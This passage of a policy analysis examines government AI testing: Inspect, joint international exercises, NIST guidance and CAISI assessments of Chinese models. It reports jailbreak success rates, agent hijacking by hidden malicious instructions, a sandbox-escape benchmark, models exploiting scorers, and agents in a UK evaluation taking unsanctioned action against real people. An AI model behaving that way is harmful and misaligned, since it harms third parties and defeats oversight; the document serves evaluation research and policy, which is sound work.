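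Government purchasing is a milder consequence. In March 2026 CAISI signed its agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) to support evaluation for USAi, a free GSA platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies were using it and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026).

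NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises methods for measuring performance, security and functionality in the work that agency staff do. GSA expects CAISI to supply tools and help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither NIST's announcement nor GSA's sets a pass mark or makes a good result a condition of purchase. GSA says it wants to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. For now, the agreement gives officials a better way to compare models, and whether it changes what developers do depends on how much weight officials give the comparison when they buy.

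Purchasing has an advantage over a pass mark because, if agencies compare suppliers, a company that is already good enough can still win business by improving. But purchasing rewards whatever the buyer cares about, and a government office may care more about accuracy on routine paperwork than about resistance to rare and dangerous misuse.

Legal liability works differently because it depends on harm rather than a test score. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them whether or not any test covers the cause. In the model, liability can raise the rewards for both tested and untested work. If both rewards rise from 1 to 1.5, each effort rises from 0.67 to 1, and neither displaces the other. Liability is less reliable in practice because victims may be unable to trace a harm to an AI model, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

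A government test can strengthen liability by putting a warning on record. If UK AISI tells a company about a new risk and the company ignores it, an injured person may find negligence easier to argue. Ritchie worries that this could discourage voluntary testing, because a company that foresees such a claim may prefer not to be told. Disclosure laws make it harder for companies to stay ignorant. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

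Companies may also tell a tester less if regulators can use the tester's findings to punish them. Ritchie would keep UK AISI separate from any new regulator and strictly limit what the two could share. That might protect UK AISI's access, but the regulator would need its own evidence to act.

### Whether a cheap tool can work without a reward

Supporters of free public tools can reasonably reply that if a government makes testing cheaper, developers may do more of it even without a new reward. UK AISI, for example, gives away optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, so that developers don't pay for runs that would add little information.

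The model supports this reply. Suppose each unit of tested effort costs the developer k for software and computing. The net reward is then b₁ + w − k, so cutting k by 0.5 has the same effect as raising w by 0.5. It also has the same drawback, because a free test for one risk draws effort away from the others. General software that makes every kind of testing cheaper avoids this. If it cuts the cost of both tasks by 0.5 in the worked example, both efforts rise from 0.67 to 1.

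But a cheap tool helps only a developer that already has some reason to do the work. With b₂ at 1 and c at 0.5, the developer does no tested work until the net reward passes 0.5. If it values that work at 0.4 and measuring costs 0.3, it does none, even if the government makes measuring free. The two views therefore disagree more about how much developers already care than about how incentives work. The saving also probably matters more to a small company than to the largest developers, which can easily afford to build their own software.

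Measuring a fault is also easier than fixing it. A free test might reveal that a model helps users attack computer networks, but the repair might take months or make the model less useful to paying customers. Some companies will fix it anyway, perhaps because they fear the publicity or because their staff insist. For the others, the test may matter mainly because it lets somebody else impose consequences. GSA, for example, needs a way to tell which of two models is more secure before it can favour that model.

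## The UK's Inspect software: influence through a free common tool

Inspect is a good test of what a government can achieve with a tool alone, because anyone may download it, users don't have to report their results, and a bad score has no consequences unless somebody else imposes them. J.J. Allaire, who had already founded the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at UK AISI, according to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025).

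The UK AI Security Institute wanted Inspect to be influential as well as convenient. Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, wrote that the open-source approach helped the institute influence "the standards and practices that other players in the market follow". The institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) presented open-source software as a way to coordinate governments, companies and academics across borders.

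### How an Inspect test works

A tester could write the hypothetical "heron-4471" test in a few lines. In simplified form, it would look like this:

```
task: find_the_code_word
  dataset:   input  = "Find the code word stored on this machine."
             target = "heron-4471"
  solver:    agent, up to 3 submissions
  tools:     bash, python
  sandbox:   docker
  scorer:    correct if the submission includes the target
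  limit:     30 messages
```

The dataset in this example has one row, but a real one might have hundreds. The solver is a loop of commands and outputs, though it can be a single request for a factual question. A solver can also tell the model to think step by step or criticise its own draft, so a score always reflects both the model and the solver. The two tools let the model run shell commands and Python programs inside a disposable Docker container. Once the scorer has marked the submission, Inspect saves a log of the run, which the tester can read message by message.

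The tester names the model only when starting the run, so they can run the same test on a competitor's model by changing a few words. The UK AI Security Institute's documentation lists support for more than 20 model providers. Switching models this easily is very useful to a state tester, which has to compare companies that would each prefer to be tested in their own way.

The design is less helpful when success is hard to write down as a target. The scorer above would pass a model that submitted the contents of an entire folder, as long as the code word was somewhere in it. It would also pass a model that deleted another user's files while searching. The log would show the damage, but the tester would have to write a scorer that checked for it. Text matching fails even on school algebra, because it treats "2x+3" and "3+2x" as different answers. Inspect's tutorial solves this by asking a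 model whether the two expressions are equivalent. That fix doesn't work for a question like whether a chatbot makes lonely people more isolated over six months, because there is no target to put in the dataset.

Small settings can matter as much as the choice of scorer. The capture-the-flag examples in Inspect's documentation allow three submissions. If a model had a 40% chance of being right each time, and the submissions were independent, it would pass about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). A tester who copied the example without thinking about that setting would nearly double the score the model would get with one submission.

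### From a software release to a full set of instructions

The UK released Inspect in May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. In November 2024, Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a collection of dozens of ready-made tests that UK AISI had prepared with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. The collection had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026.

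Besides evaluation software, serious testing requires a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to control and audit requests to model providers, and enough computing power to host large models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* described how the institute does all of this, in five layers. "Evaluate" is Inspect itself, and "Isolate" matches the strength of the containment to the danger of the test. "Connect" records researchers' requests to model providers and controls spending. "Run" covers the machines and data researchers use, and "Scale" covers hosting the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The institute published code where it could and suggested that other organisations use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". An organisation that did so would copy many more of the UK's working habits than one that only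 installed Inspect.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) no longer develops Inspect alone. Its *inspect-ai* (2026) package still lists the institute as author, but the current documentation also credits Meridian Labs, where Allaire is now a founder. His account on PyPI, where most people get Python software, lists both Inspect and Inspect Evals. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect. One of them, funded by private donors, had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and related projects in seven months, according to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*. Meridian based its package for running another large family of tests on that contributor's work.

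The way tests enter the collection has changed. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive described the original procedure in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), after running it for eight months. They looked for tests from credible sources that other researchers had cited and that were still difficult for leading models. They preferred tasks that require a model to take actions rather than answer simple questions, and gave some priority to subjects the collection covered poorly. Many of the engineers were volunteers in five-week groups. Each volunteer wrote a plan for a project manager and a colleague to review, then adapted the original researchers' code to Inspect. Maintainers read the logs to check that a model or a person could complete the tasks, and compared leading models' scores with the published ones. A difference of more than 5% required an investigation.

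This check was weaker than it looks. Full runs were expensive, so contributors often tested only a random part of the dataset, at a cost of up to $100. With 100 questions and a correct score of 50%, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, so a faulty copy that lowered scores by 5 points would still produce a score within 5 points of the published result nearly half the time.

Outside authors can add a test to the register that Generality Labs now keeps just by pointing to the test's code and documentation. The register can therefore grow without the maintainers rewriting every test, but more of the responsibility for quality probably falls on the authors.

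### Who uses Inspect, and for what

The most informative account of adoption is *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. The account is undated, but it uses UK AISI's old name, so it was probably written before February 2025. Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests into the formats its partners used, and it hoped the field would settle on Inspect, which would make tests easier to share. But it worried about losing control over design decisions, waiting longer for new features and spending weeks converting old tests.

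The UK gained an important user when Apollo switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly because Apollo could influence the tool. The software and the support were both good. Allaire's team often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

METR, another independent evaluator, has built its own cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. A member of its technical staff told the UK AI Security Institute in 2026 that Inspect was "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. The institute also says, without naming them, that other governments use Inspect and its sandboxing tools.

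Some users can be identified from other evidence. In a 2025 funding appeal for the collection that Generality Labs now maintains, Arcadia Impact listed CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND among its users. Testers used the collection to compare ways of getting the best performance from a model, to check that their equipment was configured properly before an official test, and to investigate surprising results. Two CAISI employees and six from UK AISI had sent detailed feedback in September 2025.

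Among the large developers, Anthropic has made the clearest use of Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute lists Anthropic's Petri, a framework for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment, among the software that extends Inspect. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, has made a tool for running Inspect tests on its computers. These are signs of technical influence, but they don't show that either company tests something it would otherwise have ignored, or that Anthropic uses Inspect to decide whether to release a model.

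An organisation can use Inspect for years without running a test that the UK wrote. The first example in Inspect's documentation uses SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI introduced. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* listing combines tests from Inspect Evals with others that Meridian's software makes available, and outside researchers wrote most of them. UK AISI also publishes its own tests, such as SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers, but Apollo switched to Inspect for reasons to do with the software. In some cases the UK's free software increases a developer's influence, because it makes the developer's benchmark easier for everyone else to run.

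### What the joint tests found

Government testers have used Inspect in a series of exercises to check whether different countries can get the same result from the same model. In the first exercise, in late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. They used both Inspect and Moonshot, the framework Singapore favours. Their results did not match, at least initially.

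One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of mathematical word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams then shared their code and logs and traced the differences to the limits they had set on the length of the model's reasoning and the ways they extracted the final answer from its output. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

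A reading test produced a larger gap that debugging could not remove. The UK and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the US asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving the prompt. The US score was 82.7 and the UK score was 73.3, on a measure that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. Neither score was a mistake, because the US test came closer to measuring what the model could do with help, while the UK test measured what it did with little help. Shared software can run either test, but governments still have to decide which one they need.

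The second exercise, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two cybersecurity benchmarks. This time the participants agreed on the cyber prompts beforehand, and the UK ran both benchmarks in Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that the common format saved time and made the results easier to review. However, in the language tests, which Singapore ran, human reviewers disagreed with the automatic graders in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

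The network's third exercise, summarised in a July 2025 publication, tested agents. Singapore used Moonshot to test whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The UK led the cyber tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. These tests used Inspect's standard formats for messages and tool calls. Two open models attempted 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from the InterCode benchmark, with ten attempts at each task.

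In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers changed one setting at a time. They found no statistically significant effect from rewording the agent's instructions or from removing one of its tools, the latter partly because agents found ways around the missing tool. Raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million made almost no difference. Only temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a clear effect, and only on one of the two models. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. With the original instructions and a temperature of 1.0, one model solved about 68% of InterCode attempts but 11% of Cybench attempts.

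The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* summary recommends trying several settings on a few representative tasks before the full run, because a setting that was harmless for one model or test may not be harmless for another. The first exercise had found that prompts had large effects.

### The practices that governments agreed in 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a first list of agreed practices in February 2026 and a full guide in July. The guide's most useful distinction is between scoring rules, which testers should always keep the same for every model, and prompts, which can differ between models if testers want to find the most that each can do. This would have explained the reading-test result before anyone ran the test. The guide also advises testers to inspect test items by hand where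 they can, record every change they make while improving a prompt, and avoid benchmarks on which the best models all score about the same. According to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the practices also include keeping versions of the evaluation code and reviewing detailed results for errors.

The guide is mainly for outside evaluators, and developers do not have to follow it. It does not explain how to write new tests or interpret results, and it excludes tests of agents, even though the network's largest exercise had been about them. The agreement therefore covers the easier part of the problem.

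The guide also reflects work from outside the UK. Britain coordinates the network, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, but the guide refers repeatedly to NIST's draft advice and recommends Moonshot alongside Inspect. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and says the February consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work. There is some evidence that industry reads the network's publications. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from an industry body for leading developers, links to the report on the network's second exercise, though this doesn't show that any developer changed how it trains models.

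### When everyone shares the same mistake

The first joint exercise uncovered the GSM8K problem because three teams got three different answers. If they had all used the same faulty settings, they might have agreed on 89.9% and missed the problem. The main danger of a common tool is that an error can affect every laboratory instead of just one, and agreement between testers stops being evidence that they are right. Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that their own collection could become a single point of failure or spread biased tests through the field.

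Some faults crash the test and are easy to notice, but others produce a believable score. In its appeal, Arcadia Impact mentioned badly configured tools, models that had exploited the scoring without anyone noticing, and updates to other software that changed how a test worked. Users who knew about these problems ran their own checks, often repeating work others had already done.

In the third exercise, for example, the instructions for one InterCode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. It could have changed the overall InterCode score by only about half a percentage point, since there were 790 attempts. Problems with the test machines may have mattered more. An automated search of the logs found internet-access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 "hard"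 tasks and in very few of the easy ones. The testers had defined a hard task as one that the models usually failed, so some tasks may have counted as hard because the connection didn't work.

Even the published accounts of the exercise disagree. In the full report, Seah and colleagues write that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, while the UK AI Security Institute's summary reverses the two models. The full report repeats its version in several separate analyses, so the summary is probably wrong, though someone who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect an error.

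A weak security setting could spread in the same way and do more damage than a wrong score. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on its blog that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The incident may have had nothing to do with Inspect's code, but it shows why other testers should not assume a set-up is safe just because a government uses it.

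Supporters of open software reasonably reply that private tools contain mistakes too, and outsiders have no chance of finding them. The GSM8K teams solved their problem by exchanging code and logs, and Inspect makes both easier to exchange. UK AISI engineers have also found bug reports from the collection's users helpful in improving Inspect itself. But repairs take engineering time, and in autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact expected to have less than 45 hours when it needed at least 68 to answer most reports and proposed changes promptly. Private donors provided the $50,000 it asked for. The collection's current rules let anyone report a fault with supporting logs, but an outsider who knows how to fix it can no longer simply submit the correction.

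Correcting a shared test doesn't correct every copy of it. CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, according to a UK AISI employee, and the British, Australian and EU testers then used CAISI's version in the third exercise. A fault in the original could have affected all of their tests, and fixing the original later would not automatically have fixed CAISI's version. Recording which version was used helps people find affected results afterwards. For an important test, rerunning part of it on independently written software, as the first exercise did, gives better protection, although it gives up some of the saving that made a common tool attractive.

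### What influence the UK keeps

The MIT licence leaves the UK with almost no legal control over how people use Inspect. A developer can remove a safety test, change the scoring and keep the altered version private. The UK's practical influence depends on users finding it easier to stay with the main version. Apollo expected that moving its tests to Inspect might take weeks, and moving them out would presumably take a similar effort. Each new test written for Inspect makes leaving a little harder, which gives the people who choose its defaults and formats some influence over everyone who updates.

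The UK's influence through Inspect is strongest over how people test. Inspect has given evaluators and several governments a common way to describe a task, isolate an agent and record what it did. Copying can extend this influence, as it did with Cybench, when an American adaptation of code from a UK-supported collection ended up in tests run by three other governments. But the UK did not write the Cybench tasks, and it has much less influence over what people choose to measure.

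The pattern of adoption also fits the argument that a free tool mainly helps those who already want to test. Apollo, METR and the government institutes exist partly to evaluate models, and Apollo was running its own tests before it switched to Inspect. Inspect saved them work and probably improved the results. Their use of it would affect how developers train models only if developers acted on what these organisations found.

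The UK could lose much of even this technical influence without anyone intending it. Allaire now works elsewhere, and the UK's support for the test collection has been small. Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from UK AISI for September to November 2025. It had asked for enough to increase its staff from 1.5 full-time equivalents to 3, but had to cut to 1.2 instead. If Meridian and outside donors do more of the work, Inspect may continue to thrive while the British government has less say in its design.

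The UK's best chance to influence what tests measure is probably in choosing which tests to add to the collection and maintain. The collection's maintainers have already given some priority to neglected subjects, and a well-made test of a harm that companies rarely measure would reach Apollo, METR and other governments with little extra effort. They could then run it on a developer's public model even if the developer didn't want to.

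## The US public system: NIST testbeds, guidance and published model assessments

The United States has adopted Inspect, Britain's testing software, instead of building a rival. CAISI (2026) used Inspect's built-in agent to run the agent tests in its assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST adds a closed testbed, written advice on testing, and published scores for named models, none of which free software can provide. These carry no legal penalties, so the American system is a fair test of how far publicity and advice can influence developers.

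### The centre's names, remit and agreements

The US AI Safety Institute started in 2023 with no power to regulate. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and carried out the first joint evaluation with the UK, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that a few days earlier he had talked about giving people a place to ask whether anyone had checked a model, and had added "we're not going to regulate it". The centre became industry's main contact in government for testing, and its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.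 In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nevertheless saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

He was largely right about dangerous capabilities, which the centre still tests. The larger change was in whose models the public hears about, and it evidently shows that an administration can redirect a public tester within months. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them, including how closely their answers follow Chinese Communist Party talking points. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance on AI risk.

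The centre's renaming in autumn 2026 seems to have changed little beyond terminology. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. The centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably follows from that order. NIST describes duties much like those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for backdoors and tracks how widely people use those models. The classified cyber benchmark in the June 2026 order is a separate project.

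CAISI's power to test American models comes from its agreements with developers, which NIST (2026) described in slides presented in March. CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release, and it shares its results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer also waives the terms of service that would forbid CAISI from jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring those safeguards). In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The slides predate these agreements, so they can't show whether the new partners accepted the same terms.

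Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but customers can't learn which faults CAISI found in a model or whether the developer fixed them before selling it.

Under other agreements, partners including METR, RAND, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities give CAISI private benchmarks or data, and CAISI can share improved versions of benchmarks in return. CAISI also chairs a task force through which the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and other agencies contribute expertise that a measurement institute lacks.

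### How AITE keeps its test data hidden

NIST's new testbed, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), belongs to a different part of the agency and has little to do with national security. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July.

Suppose a genomics laboratory has thousands of unpublished images and wants to know whether any AI model can read them reliably. The laboratory agrees to NIST's rules for participants and submits the images along with a task, such as picking out a particular pattern. The dataset must not already be available to anyone else. Developers then submit models, and NIST runs them on the images in an isolated environment, using the same measures for each. The laboratory learns how well the leading models do its work, and each developer learns how its model compares with the others. Developers never get the images, so they can't train the next version of their models on them.

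NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists July 2026 as the start of the programme and its evaluation plan, and August as the opening of the evaluation period. The first three tasks test how well models that handle both images and text can analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST intends to add tasks over time.

The leading developers compete mainly on other subjects. When Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it advertised the model's performance on coding benchmarks. A developer that sells coding agents has little reason to divert researchers to images from quantum science. AITE could still matter to smaller companies that sell to laboratories, because a good result might win them customers. Its influence on the largest developers will depend on whether NIST can attract data from buyers those developers want as customers, such as banks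 or hospitals.

Closed models are difficult to test in a testbed of this kind because their developers rarely let the weights leave their own servers. If the tester sends its questions to those servers instead, the developer could in principle record them. NIST has announced a research agreement on testing with private data between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without handing it over. If such methods work well enough, a hospital could test a commercial model on patients' records without showing the records to the developer or receiving the model's weights.

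### What the guidance would change

NIST has also published advice on how to test AI. The January 2026 draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) is mainly for technical staff in organisations that build, buy or evaluate AI systems. It draws partly on CAISI's work with American developers. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics, and a later draft, SP 2400-801, covers studies of how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

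Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that repairs faults in old business software. It has a benchmark of 100 repair tasks and runs the model ten times on each. The model solves 50% of them on average, and a rival has advertised a score of 46%. Without this advice, the developer might announce that its model is better at repairing software.

Under the 800-2 draft, the developer would begin by writing down the ability it wants to measure and the decision the result should inform. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should also say whether a benchmark measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. If the 100 tasks came from popular open-source projects, the developer would have to say they were a proxy for the old business software its customers own. It would run the rival's model itself under comparable conditions instead of copying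 the advertised score, because a larger reasoning budget can raise a score. It would also have to think carefully about internet access, because the model might find the original repairs online.

The statistical guidance would change the margin of error. Executive Gov explains that NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose the developer's model solves 50 of the tasks nine times in ten and the other 50 one time in ten. Its average is 50%. If the developer claims only that the model solves half of these particular tasks, the uncertainty comes from the luck of each attempt, and the standard error is:

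√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 percentage points

Customers care about tasks like these, however, and a different hundred might have contained more of the hard ones. The average scores for individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points, so the standard error for the wider claim is:

41 / √100 ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The same data therefore give a 95% interval of 50% ± 2 points for the benchmark and 50% ± 8 points for repair work of this kind. More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow the second interval, so the developer would have to write or buy more tasks. To compare its model with the rival, it should look at the difference in scores on each task, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

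NIST AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models for such estimates. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that an AI model solves a task equals the AI model's ability minus the task's difficulty, and difficulty varies randomly across the wider population of tasks. Fitting this statistical model gives an estimate of ability and shows which tasks are unusual. It can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if its assumptions suit the data.

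The late-2026 draft, on which NIST is still taking comments, addresses the person using the model, whom benchmarks leave out. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they achieve without it. A developer might recruit 40 programmers, give half of them the model and ask everyone to make the same repair. If 60% succeed with the model and 45% without it, the uplift is 15 points, but the standard error is nearly 16 points, so the model may not have helped at all. With 200 programmers in each group, the standard error would fall to about 5 points and the result would be much clearer. Uplift studies are therefore expensive, but they come closer than benchmarks to showing whether a model would help a novice build a biological weapon.

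A developer that did all this would publish more modest claims and might discover that it had been training for the wrong tasks. But developers don't have to follow the guidance, and it doesn't specify which ability they should measure. NIST is also in the early stages of working out whether such documents achieve anything. A report it published in 2026 only sketches "a possible approach" for judging whether AI standards meet their goals.

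### The first DeepSeek assessment

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models come closest to a public league table. In the first, published in September 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. In a simulated workplace, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions, a fault called agent hijacking. With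 a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Lutnick warned in the announcement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This is a sales argument as well as a security warning, so readers have reason to check how CAISI made the comparison. According to the same announcement, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

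### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In its next major assessment, published in May 2026, CAISI estimated more precisely how far behind China was. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months.

To get one number from many tests, CAISI used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

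p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. The "gap in months" is the time since an American model of similar ability came out.

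Much of the disagreement with DeepSeek came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, DeepSeek scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Companies have had years to study the public benchmark, so the wider gap on PortBench fits the suspicion that they do better on tests they can see. DeepSeek may also be worse at the work PortBench measures.

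In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In CAISI's 2026 assessment, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose for comparison. The differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI counted costs only on tasks that both models solved, but customers also pay for the tasks a model fails.

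### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is the most detailed of the reports. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. The model was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar on cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, then four months old. The table gives the percentage scores on seven of the nine benchmarks.

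| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture the flag) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
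| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test is nearly useless for ranking these models because they all get almost everything right. Most of the useful information comes from the cyber tests and PortBench, but the difference between the two Chinese models on PortBench is well within the margin of error.

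In its security tests, CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It also measured how much effort an attacker would need, using a program that repeatedly alters an attack and keeps the best versions. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. Its safeguards against cyber misuse depended heavily on how the user presented the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used jailbreaks, but refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack step by step. The government evaluation covered cyber abilities, hijacking and safeguards, on which the developer, Z.ai, had published no results.

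Later that month, CAISI and UK AISI published a quick joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, four days before the planned release of its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) warned that the network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a route through it. The assessment also gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, although CAISI had reported 21.4% about a week earlier. This small difference may come from the run or the settings.

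Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it did this because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

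Anthropic soon cited that finding in its own report on the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The report found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its figures need more checking than CAISI's. But its use of the assessment shows one way a government's results can gain an audience, since a developer's rivals have good reason to repeat them.

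### Whether the comparisons are fair

In its safeguard tests, CAISI compared different kinds of product. It ran the American models through commercial services, with whatever filters the companies offer the public, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own machines with no added filters. A customer using Z.ai's own service might get a safer product than the one CAISI measured, and CAISI acknowledges that tests of such services could give different results. Its reason for the choice is that anyone can run an open-weight model this way, and that a determined user can remove the remaining safeguards altogether. This is a good reason if the concern is a criminal downloading the model, but it is less helpful to a company choosing between two commercial services.

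For the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which it could do because it had agreements with the developers. The public cannot buy these versions, but with the safeguards on, refusals would have made the American lead in cyber tasks appear smaller than it is.

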